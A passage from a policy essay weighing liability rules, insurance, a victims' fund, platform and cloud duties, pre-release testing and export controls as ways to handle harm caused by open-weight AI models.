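Nuclear law avoids much of this search for defendants. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for accidents regardless of fault, and its suppliers generally are not, which lawyers call channelling. The operator must carry insurance, and countries may limit the amount it owes. The United States gets a similar result through insurance that covers everyone involved. Each site carries $500 million of cover, and if the damage exceeds that, all the country's reactor operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

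*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version for AI in which developers of the most advanced models would have to carry insurance and would have limited but exclusive liability for certain catastrophes. This suits AI served through an API, because the developer is usually also the operator. Trout's proposal doesn't cover harm as small as the tenant's, but if it did, she would know whom to sue.

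Channelling all liability to one party works badly for downloaded models. If that party is the person who runs the model, the only one liable may be unable to pay. If it is the developer, it must answer for models running on computers it has never seen. Even for hosted models, protecting suppliers has a drawback. A similar rule in aviation would have made Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines pay for the 737 MAX crashes and freed Boeing from liability.

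Defenders of open models could object that only the largest companies can afford catastrophe insurance, so the rule would entrench them. Pooling partly answers this, since a small developer could contribute in proportion to its size. But a nuclear pool has a fixed list of members, whereas developers of open-weight models include university groups and foreign companies that would not join.

### Making the developer pay what users cannot

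Residual liability is less drastic, because the user would pay first and the developer would pay only what the user could not. In Hay and Spier's model, this rule is preferable when most users cannot pay, but that result depends on the manufacturer passing the cost on in its price.

Suppose a million people download a model, and ten of them each cause $600,000 in injuries that they cannot pay for. If the developer were liable, it would owe $6 million, or $6 per download. A company that sold the model could add $6 to the price. A developer that gives it away could not recover the money that way, so it might stop publishing. Harmless users could then no longer download the model, while anyone who already had a copy could keep using it.

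This is the strongest point in the industry's favour. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance told lawmakers that companies in many sectors benefit from open-weight models, partly through lower AI costs. Researchers would lose too. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) mentions a study in which an open model diagnosed complex hospital cases about as well as leading closed ones. Such a model could help doctors without sending patient data to an outside company.

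A legislature could reduce these losses by limiting the rule to large commercial developers and to harm that better testing or training could have prevented. That would protect hobbyists and universities. The developer would also have a reason to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which remains more effective than a filter after the model is published.

Foreign developers are harder to hold liable, because an American judgment against a company with no American assets may be worth nothing. American enterprises already spend most of their open-model budgets on Chinese models, and the Chinese share would rise if the rule stopped only American developers from publishing. The EU's directive partly addresses this by making importers liable for foreign products. A law could treat a company that hosts a foreign model for customers as the model's importer, but someone who downloads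 the model directly would have no importer to sue.

### Compulsory insurance and a victims' fund

Governments could require providers and hosts to carry insurance, as they do airlines and truck companies. An insurer could inspect a host's filters and charge more if they were poor. But the market is moving away from covering AI, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies. A legal requirement would create demand for cover, though it might also drive out small hosts that no insurer would accept.

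The same requirement for home users would be close to unenforceable. Enforcing motor insurance depends on number plates and traffic stops, but people run models at home, out of public view. Insurers also could not check whether customers had removed a model's safeguards, so premiums would give customers no reason to keep them.

Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau may be a more practical model, because it pays victims even when nobody can trace the driver. An AI fund could collect a small levy from providers and hosts. At a tenth of a cent per million tokens, the host Fireworks, which was processing 40 trillion tokens a day in August, would pay $40,000 a day, or $14.6 million a year. That would cover 24 injuries as expensive as the tenant's. The levy would add less than 1% to the average price of using an open model.

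Such a fund would compensate the tenant no matter how the attacker had run the model. It would not deter the attacker, and customers of careful companies would pay for harm done by strangers running models on their own computers. Insured motorists in Britain already pay for a similar scheme.

### Duties for hosting sites and cloud companies

Most people find open-weight models through a few websites, and those who run the largest ones usually rent the machines from cloud companies. Lawmakers could make both kinds of company act as gatekeepers. A hosting site might have to remove models adapted for abuse imagery or fraud. A cloud company might have to record who rents enough computing power to run or train a large model. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers.

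Legal duties on hosting sites would mainly stop casual users. If every large site had such a duty, the add-ons that Civitai banned might not have reappeared on Hugging Face, but people could still share files privately.

Legal duties on cloud companies have a better chance of working for the biggest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. But customers turned away by some companies would go to careless or foreign ones. The duties would not cover smaller models that people run on their own computers.

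Researchers have reason to worry about both duties. People who study safety also remove safeguards, sometimes to show how easily it can be done, and an overcautious site operator might delete their files along with those of criminals. The law could let identified researchers keep such files in restricted collections. Privacy is easier to protect if the cloud company records only who rented the machines, as a car-hire firm checks a licence, and not what they typed.

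### Testing before release

Aircraft need a certificate before they carry passengers, and the MONITOR Act would introduce something similar for advanced AI models. The Trump administration already runs an informal version but has not published the framework, so it is unclear even which models it covers, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

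Testing matters more for open weights because the developer cannot withdraw them if it finds a fault later. A provider can ask testers to examine the model together with its filters, but testers of open weights should assume that users will remove the safeguards, and measure what the model can do without them.

Nobel and colleagues warn that some licensing schemes would effectively ban open models. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have imposed monitoring and other duties after release, which no developer can perform on copies it doesn't control. A law can avoid this by judging an open model only at release. Some models would still fail, because they would have to be safe enough in anyone's hands to pass.

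Licensing may also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would spare small developers, but would also miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop.

American licensing cannot stop a developer in Beijing from publishing model weights. Testing closed models still has some value, because when testers find a dangerous skill in one, defenders learn what downloadable models may soon be able to do.

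### Export controls

Export controls work best before a developer publishes a model's weights. American rules generally do not cover software and technology that are already freely available, so publishing the weights usually takes them outside the rules. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

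Chips are the most obvious thing to restrict, because they are physical goods, few companies design the best ones, and a developer needs a great many to train a leading model. Restricting them is also the only measure discussed here that directly affects foreign developers, because it applies before they have anything to publish. It has much less effect on existing models, which people can run on hardware they already own.

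Chip controls depend on how strictly the government applies them. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Some members of Congress want stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

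Controls on hosted models take effect much faster and sometimes affect more people than the government intended. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.
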